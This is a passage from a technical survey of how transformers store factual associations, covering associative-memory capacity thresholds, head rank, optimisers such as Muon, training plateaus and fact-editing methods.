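| Counting bound, 2 bits per weight | about 280 |
| (m/d) × ln m | about 700 |
| (m/d) × (ln m)², for softmax | about 7,600 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, and the real value of 768 lies between them. Adler's fits to small layers would change the third row by less than a factor of two, but they come from the version without softmax. So it is uncertain whether one layer of this size could hold an arbitrary relation for every token.

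The growth of capacity with size is clearer. Under the convention that D = d, the third formula allows about d²/ln m relations, which is about 55,000 for d = 768 and about 6 million for d = 8,192.

### Tasks that need wide heads

Other tasks favour a few wide heads. In one task studied by Amsel and colleagues, the layer receives a query vector and several candidate vectors, all of length 1, and must return the candidate nearest to the query. One head of full width can do this for any number of candidates. Its QK matrix is a large multiple of the identity, so the nearest candidate gets the highest score and nearly all the attention.

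Narrow heads can't do this efficiently in one layer, even with only two candidates. If each head has width r and the permitted squared error is ε, the number of heads must grow at least as fast as d/r raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. Each head projects the candidates onto only r directions, and all d directions are equally informative. The proof allows attention to be any function of those r coordinates, so a better scoring rule wouldn't help.

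A head of width 1 with random weights picks the nearer of two candidates slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote among many such heads would usually be right. A single attention layer can't count the votes, because it adds up the heads' outputs and produces a mixture of the two candidates. A second layer can count them if each candidate carries a label. The known construction uses on the order of d³/ε² heads and handles only two candidates. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no narrow-headed transformer of fixed size works for every number of candidates, whatever its depth.

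In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) trained transformers to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions, and the results agreed with the theory. With one layer, a single head of width 64 was enough, but 128 heads of width 32 failed despite having 64 times as many attention parameters. Adding layers narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit for in-context regression. The prompt contains example vectors, each followed by its dot product with a hidden vector, and the model must predict the dot product for a new example vector. Six-layer transformers with eight heads failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the example vectors.

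In one comparison, eight ordinary heads failed even with an embedding dimension of 512, while one full-width head succeeded at that size. Kuang and colleagues then gave eight heads full-rank QK matrices, built from far fewer parameters than unrestricted ones. That model needed an embedding dimension of only 256, so having many heads was not itself the problem.

### Why both results can hold

The two groups of tasks differ mainly in their margins. Adler's tokens come from a fixed list, and a correct pair of signatures matches perfectly while an incorrect pair hardly matches. Compressing the vectors to a width of order log m preserves most of this margin. In the nearest-neighbour task, the vectors can be anything, and the best candidate may be only slightly better than the next.

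For two random candidates in 64 dimensions, the scores typically differ by about 0.18. Projecting the vectors onto 16 random directions disturbs that difference by about 0.3, so the head often picks the wrong candidate. The rule is simple, just the identity matrix, but applying it takes all 64 dimensions. In Adler's relations, by contrast, tokens are easy to tell apart, and the capacity goes to storing which tokens belong together.

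Some tasks need more than one head for other reasons. Tesfaye and colleagues (2026) report in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* that training reliably found one-head solutions for directed graphs without cycles. For directed graphs with cycles, they report that one-head models struggled but training reliably found two-head solutions.

The results do conflict as advice on how to divide a fixed budget among the attention heads of a language model. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so Adler's construction would use about 29 heads for d = 1,024, yet BERT did better with 8 heads than with 32. But the difference was less than half a point on reading comprehension, which involves much more than looking up token pairs.

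Language models also fall between the two kinds of task. Their input tokens come from a fixed list, but in later layers each vector mixes information from many tokens. Kuang and colleagues write that language modelling doesn't seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck. They expect their high-rank QK matrices to help with intrinsically high-dimensional data, especially scientific data.

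## How many pairs one matrix can hold

Adler's formulas give the rate at which the number of relations that attention can store grows with its width, but not the constant factor. The linear associative memory, a single d × d matrix W, is simpler and has an exact limit. It maps the vector of a cue, such as "France", to a vector that should score higher with "Paris" than with any other answer. An attention head's OV matrix does the same with the token that the head attends to. Unlike an MLP, the memory has no nonlinearity. Its cue and answer vectors are random and fixed, whereas on the circle every vector could take the best place.

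### Signal and cross-talk

The simplest way to fill W is to add up one table for each of the n pairs:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Here vᵢ is the vector of cue i and uᵢ is the vector of its answer. The matrix uᵢvᵢᵀ, called an outer product, maps any input to uᵢ scaled by the input's dot product with vᵢ. For cue i, the score W gives answer j is therefore the sum of (uⱼ·uₖ)(vₖ·vᵢ) over all stored pairs k.

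Suppose every vector has d independent Gaussian coordinates and a length close to 1. For the right answer, the signal is the term with k = i, which is about 1. Nearly every other term is the product of two chance overlaps of about 1/√d each, so its size is about 1/d. These terms have random signs, so n of them add up to cross-talk with a standard deviation of √n/d. A wrong answer's score is almost entirely cross-talk.

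With d = 1,024 and 10,000 pairs, the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Each query has 9,999 wrong answers, and the largest of n draws from a zero-mean Gaussian is near √(2 ln n) standard deviations, or 4.3 here. For a typical query, the highest-scoring wrong answer therefore scores about 0.42, below the right answer's score of about 1, so the query returns the right answer. With 100,000 pairs, the standard deviation rises to 0.31 and the highest wrong score to about 1.48, so a typical query returns a wrong answer.

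Recall of a typical query should break down when the strongest competitor draws level with the signal, which happens at

d² = 2n ln n.

For d = 1,024, this gives about 48,600 pairs. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reaches the same growth rate by counting. A matrix chosen before the pairs are drawn has a 1/n chance of ranking the right answer first for one random pair, and a chance of about e^(−n ln n) of doing so for all n independent pairs. Training can adjust d² numbers to overcome these odds, so n ln n can grow only in proportion to d². At 48,600 pairs, W stores about 0.72 bits per number about which answer belongs to which cue.

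*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) shows that cross-talk can cause an error with only three stored pairs if their vectors overlap in an unlucky way. For example, suppose "France" overlaps by 0.6 with both "Spain" and "Portugal", and "Madrid" overlaps by 0.8 with "Lisbon", while "Paris" is perpendicular to both. For the cue "France", "Paris" scores 1. "Madrid" gets 0.6 from the Spain pair and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from the Portugal pair, for a total of 1.08, which is more than "Paris" scores.

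### The exact threshold

The estimate of 2n ln n is exact for large matrices. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues prove in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) that if d²/(n ln n) stays above 2 as d and n grow, some matrix almost certainly ranks every right answer first, and if the ratio stays below 2, almost certainly no matrix does.

The plain sum of outer products falls short of this limit. The estimate above was for a typical query, but here all n queries have to succeed, and cross-talk also disturbs the right answers' own scores. The largest drop among the n right answers' scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, as much as the strongest competitor gains. The gap of 1 has to cover both the drop and the gain, so the cross-talk must be half as large as in the earlier estimate, and d² four times as large. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum succeeds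 when d² exceeds 8n ln n, which allows about 13,750 pairs at d = 1,024. They write that the constant 8 can't be improved. An earlier proof, by Nichani and colleagues, needed d² to exceed a large constant times n(ln n)⁴.

To reach the higher limit, Barnfield and colleagues set aside a small share of the d coordinates. They store all the pairs as a plain sum in the remaining coordinates and find the pairs whose right answer doesn't outscore every other answer by a comfortable margin. These pairs are a vanishing share of the total. The reserved coordinates then hold a second sum of only these pairs, each weighted just enough to make its right answer score highest. Because the vectors' reserved coordinates are independent of the others, the second sum adds too little cross-talk to change the top answer for any other pair.

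The impossibility half of the proof compares answers two at a time. For cue i, the right answer's lead over answer j is the sum of the entrywise products of W and the matrix (uᵢ − uⱼ)vᵢᵀ. All n(n − 1) leads have to be positive. If some of these matrices, multiplied by positive weights, add up to zero, then their leads, multiplied by the same weights, also add up to zero and can't all be positive. With too many pairs, such weights almost certainly exist. The argument about "red up" and "blue down" had the same form, with four leads instead of thousands.

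Giorlandino and colleagues trained W by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss and found that its scores were distributed differently from those of the plain sum. The wrong answers' scores still followed a Gaussian. The right answers' scores gathered just above the level that the strongest wrong answers reach, whereas in the plain sum they scatter around their own higher average as widely as the wrong answers' scores do around theirs. The trained matrix therefore uses little capacity to raise scores that are already high enough to win.

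Both teams found that trained matrices of moderate size hold more than the formula predicts. Part of the reason is that √(2 ln n) overestimates the largest draw. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian draws averages 3.85 standard deviations instead of 4.29, and the relative error shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln n. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected threshold,

d² ≈ n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n),

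which they derived from a simplified model with independent comparisons. Their simulations, at seven values of d, gave −2.97 for the coefficient that the conjecture puts at −3. At d = 1,024, the correction would raise the limit from 48,600 pairs to about 70,000, though smaller terms that the conjecture leaves out could still shift this figure. The capacities below come from the uncorrected formulas and are probably too low for the same reason.

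### What a narrower matrix loses

An OV matrix has far fewer independent directions than d. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore also studied W as a product of a d × m and an m × d matrix, which limits its rank to m. Their threshold depends on the singular values of a large random matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of d perpendicular directions. On a suitable scale, they lie between 0 and 2 with density ρ(σ) = √(4 − σ²)/π, a quarter of an ellipse. The limit is

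n ln n / d² = ½ ∫ σ² ρ(σ) dσ,

where the integral covers only the largest m/d of the singular values. Over all of them it equals 1, which brings back the threshold of ½.

| Rank at d = 1,024 | n ln n / d² | Pairs | Share of full-rank pairs | Share of free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.500 | 48,600 | 100% | 100% |
| 512 | 0.447 | 43,800 | 90% | 75% |
| 256 | 0.311 | 31,500 | 65% | 44% |
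| 64 | 0.105 | 11,700 | 24% | 12% |

For half rank, the formula gives 0.447, but one figure caption in the paper has 0.46. There are m(2d − m) free parameters instead of 2dm, because some changes to the two factors cancel in their product.

As the rank is lowered, capacity falls more slowly than the number of free parameters because the weakest directions contribute little. The weaker half of the singular values accounts for about 11 per cent of the sum of squares, compared with half in the identity matrix. The memory needs about 22 free parameters per pair at full rank and about 11 at rank 64, the width of many attention heads.

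If sixteen heads of width 64 all attend equally to the same token, their OV matrices add up to a single 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, so their combined limit is again about 48,600 pairs, not sixteen times the 11,700 for one head. To exceed that limit, the heads would have to respond to different cues.

The rank-limited formula has a weaker proof than the full-rank threshold. In the original problem, all cues share one list of answers, so the comparisons depend on one another. Giorlandino and colleagues introduced a decoupled version in which every cue has its own independent list of competitors. For this version, they prove that a matrix of the given rank can store the pairs below the limit but not above it. For the original problem, they prove only that the capacity is at least this large. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, produced the first draft of the proof, which the researchers checked and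 revised. Trained matrices had indistinguishable accuracy on the two versions at quarter, half and full rank, so the limit probably holds for both.

The formula assumes that the rank is a fixed fraction of d, so the two versions no longer match if the rank stays at, say, 2 while d grows. *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of fine-tuning that adds a product of two thin matrices to frozen weights. In the paper's theory, an adapter on a model's last MLP memorises a text by learning to produce each token from the text before it. The inputs are linearly independent, so the adapter can map them to any points in its few dimensions.

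An adapter of rank R, with an output of N dimensions and a much larger vocabulary of M tokens, can store a text of at most about NR/(2 ln(M/N)) tokens. For R = 2, N = 800 and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, this is about 160 tokens. Without the frozen weights, the rank-2 adapter arranges the text's tokens around a circle and keeps the rest of the vocabulary inside it. As on the earlier circle, the margin shrinks towards zero as more tokens are added. Stepanyants and colleagues show that the frozen weights prevent this, because they already favour some of the correct tokens. The adapter then stores an association more strongly the less probable it was under the original model.

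### The right answer near the top of the list

When W holds too many pairs, the right answers fall gradually in the ranking. Under the Gaussian approximation of Barnfield and colleagues, a typical right answer ranks around 60th when the plain sum holds 100,000 pairs at d = 1,024. About one in eight still ranks first, and about one in six ranks below 1,300th. These errors can't be spotted by looking for a low top score, because the wrong answer in first place usually scores higher than a typical right answer.

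A matrix can do better if training aims for a place near the top instead of first place. Barnfield and colleagues replace the strongest competitor by the average of the strongest share r of competitors. A right answer that beats this average must lie within the top share r itself. The new condition avoids the logarithm, because the average of the top 1 per cent stays at about 2.67 standard deviations however many competitors there are. For small r, the limit is very nearly

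n/d² = 1/(1 + t²),

where t is the average, in standard deviations, of the largest share r of Gaussian draws. At d = 1,024, a matrix can keep almost all right answers in the top 0.1 per cent for about 85,000 pairs, in the top 1 per cent for 129,000, and in the top 10 per cent for 258,000. With 100,000 pairs, the list has to contain about 270 answers.

"Almost all" is a weaker requirement than the one behind the earlier threshold, since a vanishing share of the cues may fail. The list also gets longer as the number of pairs grows. Even so, such a ranking could be useful inside a transformer, where later layers can combine it with other evidence. If the relation is "capital of", for instance, they could rule out every candidate that isn't a city. Barnfield and colleagues mention this kind of refinement as a motivation but don't test whether transformers do it.

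### Common and rare pairs

The thresholds so far treat all pairs alike, but some facts appear in training text far more often than others. Cabannes and colleagues assume that the x-th most common cue has frequency proportional to x^(−a), where a > 1, as in Zipf's law for words. They multiply each outer product in W by a weight and measure the error as the share of occurrences, not of distinct pairs, for which W gives the wrong output.

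Their cues also share only a few answers, five in the experiments, which lowers the capacity. Pairs with the same answer overlap fully on the answer side, so each adds cross-talk of about 1/√d instead of 1/d. The matrix can then hold only about d pairs instead of about d²/(2 ln n).

If all pairs have equal weight, the memory fails almost completely until d is about as large as the number of pairs. Weighting pairs by frequency preserves the common ones, and the error falls as d^(−(a−1)/2a). The error falls faster, as d^(−(a−1)), if the matrix stores only the most common pairs, up to about d of them, with equal weight. Cabannes and colleagues prove that no other weighting gives a faster rate for random vectors. With a = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many dimensions when the weights follow frequency, but only twice as many when the matrix stores just the most common pairs.

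Frequency weighting does badly because noise from the most common pairs hides the rarer ones. A pair's signal is proportional to its frequency, while the most common pair adds noise of about its own frequency divided by √d. Pairs whose signal is below this noise are lost, even when the matrix has room for them. The cutoff also loses rare pairs, but only those it is set to exclude, and it stores the rest with equal weight.

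Training on only T examples adds an error of about T^(−(1−1/a)), because some pairs never appear. Adding dimensions can't reduce this error. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) extends these laws to training data that lacks the rarest pairs entirely, as text generated by another model may. The error stops improving in that case too.

Real word frequencies are flatter than these laws require. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) measured exponents of about 0.94 in two collections of English text. Their model uses a random vector of limited width for each word to predict the next one. With exponents below 1, rare words make up so much of the text that, as the vocabulary grows, widths much smaller than the vocabulary remove almost none of the avoidable error. The result is less extreme at practical sizes. For a vocabulary of 50,257 and an exponent of 0.944,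 their equation predicts that a width of 768 leaves about 60 per cent of that error.

However, Enoch and Dohmatob measure squared error in the predicted probabilities, and a model can rank the right word first without getting its probability right. Their exponents are also for single words, and the frequencies of facts could follow a steeper or flatter curve.

### How training chooses the weights

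In a real model, the weights of the pairs result from training and depend partly on the learning rate. In the approximation that Cabannes and colleagues use for training on one example at a time, a pair gains weight whenever it appears, but gains less once the model predicts it well. A small learning rate therefore leaves the weights nearly proportional to how often the pairs appear. A large one quickly brings common pairs to the point where their weights stop growing, so rare pairs can catch up. But in a matrix with too few dimensions, a large update for one pair can erase others.

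The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, has a larger effect in recent theory. Muon, which some developers now use to train large language models, keeps the directions of each gradient matrix but makes its singular values approximately equal. Common pairs dominate the largest singular values, so equalising the values gives rarer pairs a larger share of the update.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, separate this effect from interference by giving all cues and answers perpendicular vectors, so there is no cross-talk and enough room for every pair. Under ordinary gradient descent, a pair's loss after t steps is still about 1/(pt), where p is its frequency, so a pair that is 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Under Muon, the losses of all pairs fall together and exponentially. When some training labels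 are wrong, the gap between Muon's total loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/T² over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Under gradient descent, the gap can't shrink faster than T^(−(1−1/a)) when the frequencies of groups of pairs follow a power law with exponent a.

Cross-talk returns in the setting of *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026), where the vectors are random and each cue has its own answer. The first step of gradient descent produces almost exactly the frequency-weighted sum and stores roughly the d^(1/(2a)) most common pairs. One step of Muon stores roughly d^(1+1/(2a)), or d times as many. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with d = 1,024 and a = 1.5, gradient descent stores about 10 pairs and Muon about 10,300. Muon's first step matches Newton's method, which needs second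 derivatives, but Muon falls behind when the answer vectors favour some directions over others.

Muon can only store pairs that appear in its training examples, so its advantage over gradient descent depends on batch size. With small batches, both methods store the same number of pairs. For a = 1.5, larger batches stop helping gradient descent at about √d examples and Muon at about d². At d = 1,024, these limits are 32 and about a million examples, again ignoring constants.

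Muon's advantage over gradient descent shrinks over many steps. Kim and colleagues analyse this with a simplified gradient that omits pairs the matrix has already learned. Gradient descent takes about 2a steps to store d pairs, while Muon stores more than d in one step. After that, both improve at the same rate and approach a capacity of about d², up to logarithmic factors. In this model, the choice of optimiser affects how early the matrix stores rare pairs, but not how many pairs it can eventually store.

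Most of these comparisons are with plain gradient descent, although Adam and its variants have long been the standard for language models. Li and colleagues also analyse a simplified form of Adam that keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. It would treat common and rare pairs equally if every pair had its own coordinate. But each pair is spread across many coordinates, so the common pairs determine most of the signs, and the updates for rare ones can point the wrong way. In simulations with 100 pairs, AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, also learned common and rare pairs unevenly. Li and colleagues also trained a language model with about 100 million parameters, and its loss improved faster with more data under Muon than under gradient descent. That experiment measured overall loss, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from rare facts.

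## A one-layer transformer trained on invented facts

A single matrix can map one cue to one answer, but recalling a fact takes two cues, such as "France" and "capital". "France" alone could lead to Paris, the euro or the name of a president, and "capital" alone could lead to any of about 200 cities. A prompt also contains irrelevant words. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, designed a small task with both difficulties and worked out what a one-layer transformer needs to solve it.

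The task has S subjects and R relations. Each of the S × R pairs has one answer, picked at random from the D answers that belong to the relation, and no answer belongs to two relations. A prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions, with noise tokens everywhere else and an end marker in the last position. The model has to produce the answer after the end marker. Because the answers are random, the model can't infer any fact from the others.

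### Facts in the attention heads or in the MLP

Nichani and colleagues prove that either half of the layer can hold all the facts. Suppose it has H heads of width h and an MLP with m hidden neurons. Perfect accuracy is possible if one of these conditions holds, where ≳ means "at least, apart from logarithmic factors":

- **Facts in the attention heads:** H × h ≳ S + R, and d ≳ max(R, D)
- **Facts in the MLP:** H × h ≳ S + R, and m × d ≳ S × R

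In both cases, the heads must pick out the S + R meaningful tokens from the noise, and a head of width h can handle only about h of them.

The OV matrices store the facts in the heads by mapping each subject to the sum of all its answers and each relation to the sum of all the answers that belong to it. "France" adds 1 to Paris, to the euro and to the French president, while "capital" adds 1 to Paris, Rome, Madrid and every other capital, so only Paris scores 2. The output contains about R + D answer vectors, whose chance overlaps with any one wrong answer add up to roughly √((R + D)/d). This interference has to stay well below Paris's lead of 1, so d must exceed both R and D.

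This scheme requires that relations not share answers. If someone was born in Rome and lives in Paris, and other people were born in Paris, both cities score 2 for "born in", so the scores don't distinguish them. The scheme also needs a large d when a relation has many possible answers. A century has about 36,500 possible birth dates, so with one token per date, d would have to be at least that large.

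The MLP version avoids both problems. The heads pass on the sum of the subject's vector and the relation's vector, and the MLP treats each sum as a separate cue. Its hidden layer in effect raises the overlap between two cues to a power k, the same step Alon used to bound the rank of a table. When k is 3, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, so the memory can hold many more cues than a linear one. The proof assumes a polynomial in place of the usual ReLU, and it needs at least about as many neurons as there are facts sharing any one answer. Facts about the same subject are harder to separate because their cues share one of their two vectors and so overlap by about half.

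Nichani and colleagues then trained models of more than 20 shapes and searched for the largest set of facts that each could learn with 99 per cent accuracy. The size of that set grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, whether they were in the attention heads or the MLP. For a fixed set of 1,024 facts, with 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 answers per relation, larger attention heads could compensate for a smaller MLP. A larger MLP could also compensate for smaller attention heads, but only if the heads stayed above a minimum size, as the condition on H × h suggests.

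No method could do much better. Even with the list of answers for each relation, a model needs log₂ D bits per fact to record which of the D answers is right. That is 3 bits for each of the 1,024 facts, or 3,072 bits in total, plus the bits needed to store the lists.

The guarantee for attention alone is much weaker if the facts lack this structure. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* proves that one layer can memorise at least H × h + d arbitrary associations between a whole prompt and its next token. This is the same formula as Wong's estimate of a layer's rank, and it gives 1,536 for the dimensions of GPT-2 small. The limit for the structured task scales as d × H × h, which is about 590,000 for the same dimensions, before logarithmic factors. Trained layers memorised more than the guaranteed minimum. In experiments with 50 tokens and d = 10, the number of memorised associations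 grew linearly with the number of heads and with the square of their width.

### The relation first, the subject later

A model with room for all the facts doesn't necessarily learn them all at once. To study the order in which the model learns, Nichani and colleagues simplified it to one attention head without softmax and gave all tokens perpendicular embeddings. They prove that training eventually brings the loss to zero. But if there are many more subjects than relations, the model first goes through a stage where its answers depend only on the relation. When asked for the capital of France, it may name any country's capital.

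The model learns relations before subjects because each relation appears more often. A given relation is in one prompt out of R, and a given subject is in only one out of S. A token's effect on the output is the product of an attention score and an OV entry. Both start near zero, and growth in either one speeds up growth in the other, so the early difference between relations and subjects becomes large. By the time the model has learned which answers go with which relation, the weights for subjects are still close to zero.

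In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started near ln 32, or 3.5, which is the loss from guessing among all 32 answers. It then levelled off at ln 8, or 2.1, where the model was guessing among the 8 answers that fit the relation. It later fell to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects here, so this plateau seems to occur more widely than the proof covers. A softmax head with random embeddings also went through the plateau.

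Nichani and colleagues call this the hallucination stage because the model gives plausible but incorrect answers. Unlike the errors described so far, these happen because the model hasn't trained for long enough. Its perpendicular embeddings produce no cross-talk, and it has enough capacity for every fact. The model also isn't confident in its answers. With 200 countries, it would give each capital a probability of about half a per cent, which is a fair estimate if you ignore the country.

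Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same plateau in a more realistic model, an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, but its accuracy then stayed for a long time at the level achievable from those frequencies alone. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

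Attention seems to hold the model back. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposed them on new models throughout their training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. With patterns from very early in training, they learned more slowly than with untrained ones, because the early patterns attended to the words that indicate the attribute instead of the person's name, so errors in the answer couldn't correct what the model had stored about the name.

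The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, presumably because the model could develop the right attention patterns on the common people and reuse them for everyone else. But the rare people then took longer to learn, and the model could overfit to the common ones.

Zucchet and colleagues also use "hallucination", but for overconfident answers about people who weren't in the training data. These answers began when the model started to learn about individuals, which is when the stage described by Nichani and colleagues ends. A model that relies on the relation alone spreads its probability over the possible answers. Once it also uses names, an unfamiliar name can produce a confident answer.

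Longer prompts make it harder to learn where to look. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, study a simpler task in which one marked token among L determines the answer, and there is no relation. The embeddings are random, so cross-talk is present during training. When noise from the MLP's random weights dominates, the number of examples that their training method needs grows as

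V × L² / (d × √m),

where V is the number of tokens to learn. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples the number of examples, and halving d doubles it. Packing facts into fewer dimensions thus saves parameters but costs training data, although short prompts allow a model to be close to the optimum in both. The analysis covers only three gradient steps. Longer training showed a qualitatively similar pattern.

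### Why a narrow lead isn't enough

The capacities proved by Nichani and colleagues require only that the right answer score highest. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, ask how large its lead is. The title refers to Hebbian memory, another name for a memory that adds up outer products. With vᵢ for the cue of fact i and uᵢ for its answer, as before, the margin over a competing answer uⱼ is

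(uᵢ − uⱼ)·uᵢ K(vᵢ, vᵢ) + Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ)·uₖ K(vₖ, vᵢ),

where the sum covers every other stored fact k. The first term is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk. K measures how similar two cues look in the MLP's hidden layer. In a linear memory, it is just their dot product.

In the MLP that Garcia and colleagues construct, each hidden neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input. With very many neurons, K becomes the squared dot product, which is only about 1/d for unrelated cues. With m neurons, K also has a random error of about 1/√m, and this is the larger of the two if m is below d². Each stored fact then contributes a cue overlap of about 1/√m times an answer overlap of about 1/√d. As in the linear memory, the contributions partly cancel. Those of F facts add up to about √(F/(md)), and the worst competitor raises this by a factor of √(log F). For random cues and answers, the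 smallest margin is therefore at least

1 − C√(F log F/(md)),

where C is a constant. If m = d, the cross-talk has the same size as in the linear memory, apart from the constant, and more neurons reduce it further. The margin stays positive as long as F log F grows no faster than md. No design can improve on this growth rate, because an arbitrary assignment of F answers to F cues takes about F log F bits to store.

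The construction by Nichani and colleagues has a much weaker guarantee, which falls short of the optimum by a factor of up to (log F)¹¹. For 1,000 facts, that factor is more than a billion, so the guarantee is of little use at practical sizes. The measured gap was far smaller. To store the same number of facts, their construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version by Garcia and colleagues, which fits its weights to the cues and answers instead of drawing them at random. That version needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent.

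Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of its own outputs, once its hidden features are rescaled to be uncorrelated. But this is an algebraic identity that holds whatever the MLP outputs, so it doesn't show that training stores facts one outer product at a time.

A positive margin is enough when the MLP receives exactly the cue it was built for. In a transformer, its input is the output of attention, which also includes a little of the other words in the prompt. Suppose a linear memory scores Paris 0.03 higher than Madrid for "France", and Madrid 1 higher than Paris for "Spain". If attention delivers 95 per cent "France" and 5 per cent "Spain", Paris's lead becomes 0.95 × 0.03 − 0.05 × 1, or about −0.02, and the model answers Madrid.

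Garcia and colleagues tested this by training attention to find a key token among junk tokens and then freezing it. They then inserted MLPs of various widths, each storing 2,048 facts. On its own, an MLP could return every fact as soon as its smallest margin was above zero. The combined model became reliable only at larger widths, where the margin was well above zero. The largest deviation between what attention delivered and the stored cue grew with the number of junk tokens, so longer prompts require a larger margin.

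The way an MLP is trained matters for the same reason. In another experiment, an MLP trained with the usual cross-entropy loss gave the right answer for every fact when tested on its own, but the transformer around it reached only about 90 per cent accuracy. Training an MLP of the same size to reproduce the full answer vectors brought the transformer above 99 per cent. In an earlier paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, an overlapping team (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reported a trade-off between how many facts an MLP can store and how well a transformer can use it.

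The number of facts that a transformer block can use also grows at the optimal rate, as long as the noise stays within a limit. In these tests, the best version by Garcia and colleagues needed at most three times as many parameters as trained MLPs. The earlier construction needed 15 to 63 times as many as that version.

Each transformer in this comparison had to keep working, without further training, when its MLP was replaced with one holding different facts. When the transformers only had to answer correctly about the facts they were trained on, most versions stored two to eight times as many facts for the same number of parameters. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the attention layer had learned some of the facts, much as the attention layer and the MLP both stored facts in the experiments by Nichani and colleagues.

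### Crowded cues and answers

In real models, the vectors for similar names lie close together, as do those for similar places. This makes the bound by Garcia and colleagues worse than it is for randomly scattered vectors. Crowded cues make a question activate more of the wrong facts, and crowded answers make those facts distort the result more. If the same facts have both crowded cues and crowded answers, the errors reinforce one another instead of partly cancelling. This happens, for instance, if the cues for Slovakia and Slovenia overlap and so do the answers Bratislava and Ljubljana. Crowded answers also weaken the signal, because the correct answer has a smaller lead over a neighbour that points in almost the same direction.

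These effects multiply, and the number of parameters needed grows with the square of their product. For example, doubling the crowding of the cues quadruples the number of parameters needed. When Garcia and colleagues stretched random cues and answers along one direction to make them more alike, the measured margin closely followed this prediction. The same was true for vectors from the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. These tests of the margin used sets of at most 128 pairs of MLP inputs and outputs.

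Dugan and colleagues had summarised how crowded the answers are in one number, the smallest margin that remains when each output points in the best possible direction. This number predicted the required MLP size with an R² above 0.97, for both trained and constructed MLPs. The best direction for an answer isn't always that of its own vector. If two answer vectors point the same way and one is twice as long, an output equal to the shorter vector selects the longer one. The output has to point in the opposite direction to select the shorter one.

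### Editing as a test of interference

Changing a stored fact and checking the others is a direct way to measure interference. *ALOE* (2026) splits editing into deciding what to write and deciding which internal states should receive it. If the change applies too narrowly, the model gives the new answer only for the wording used in the edit, and if it applies too broadly, other answers change too. The paper lists damage to other facts about the same subject as one of the known failures of current methods.

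Garcia and colleagues tested ways of editing facts in a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books and stored all of these facts in one MLP. They assigned new authors to up to 10 per cent of the books. Their own method trains a new MLP on the complete revised list and replaces the old one with it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They compared it with three methods that alter the existing MLP's output matrix. ROME makes a rank-1 change for each fact, MEMIT changes many facts at once, and AlphaEdit tries to restrict the change to directions that the other facts don't use.

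| Method, with 1,638 facts edited | Edited facts correct | Other facts still correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the MLP | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 |

The score is the harmonic mean of the two columns and accuracy on reworded questions about the edited facts, so one very low value brings it close to zero. According to the paper's introduction, earlier methods fell to about 30 per cent, which doesn't match these results.

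ROME and MEMIT scored almost the same, but ROME wrote most of the new facts and destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT kept the old facts and wrote almost none of the new. AlphaEdit did best of the three, but it had little free space to work with, because the output matrix reads from 512 hidden neurons and the 14,746 facts to be preserved will normally use all 512 directions to some extent. When only 2 per cent of the facts were edited, AlphaEdit still scored 0.924, but ROME had already lost all but 0.9 per cent of the other facts.

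A second test used a constructed MLP of twice the width, and the best of the three local methods scored 0.847 at 10 per cent. This fits the margin formula, in which more neurons mean less cross-talk, but the two MLPs also differed in how they were made.

Replacing the MLP requires a complete list of the facts it holds, and Garcia and colleagues designed their transformer to keep all of those facts in one replaceable part. An ordinary language model wouldn't offer this advantage. The test also used only one relation, so it couldn't show damage to other facts about the same book.

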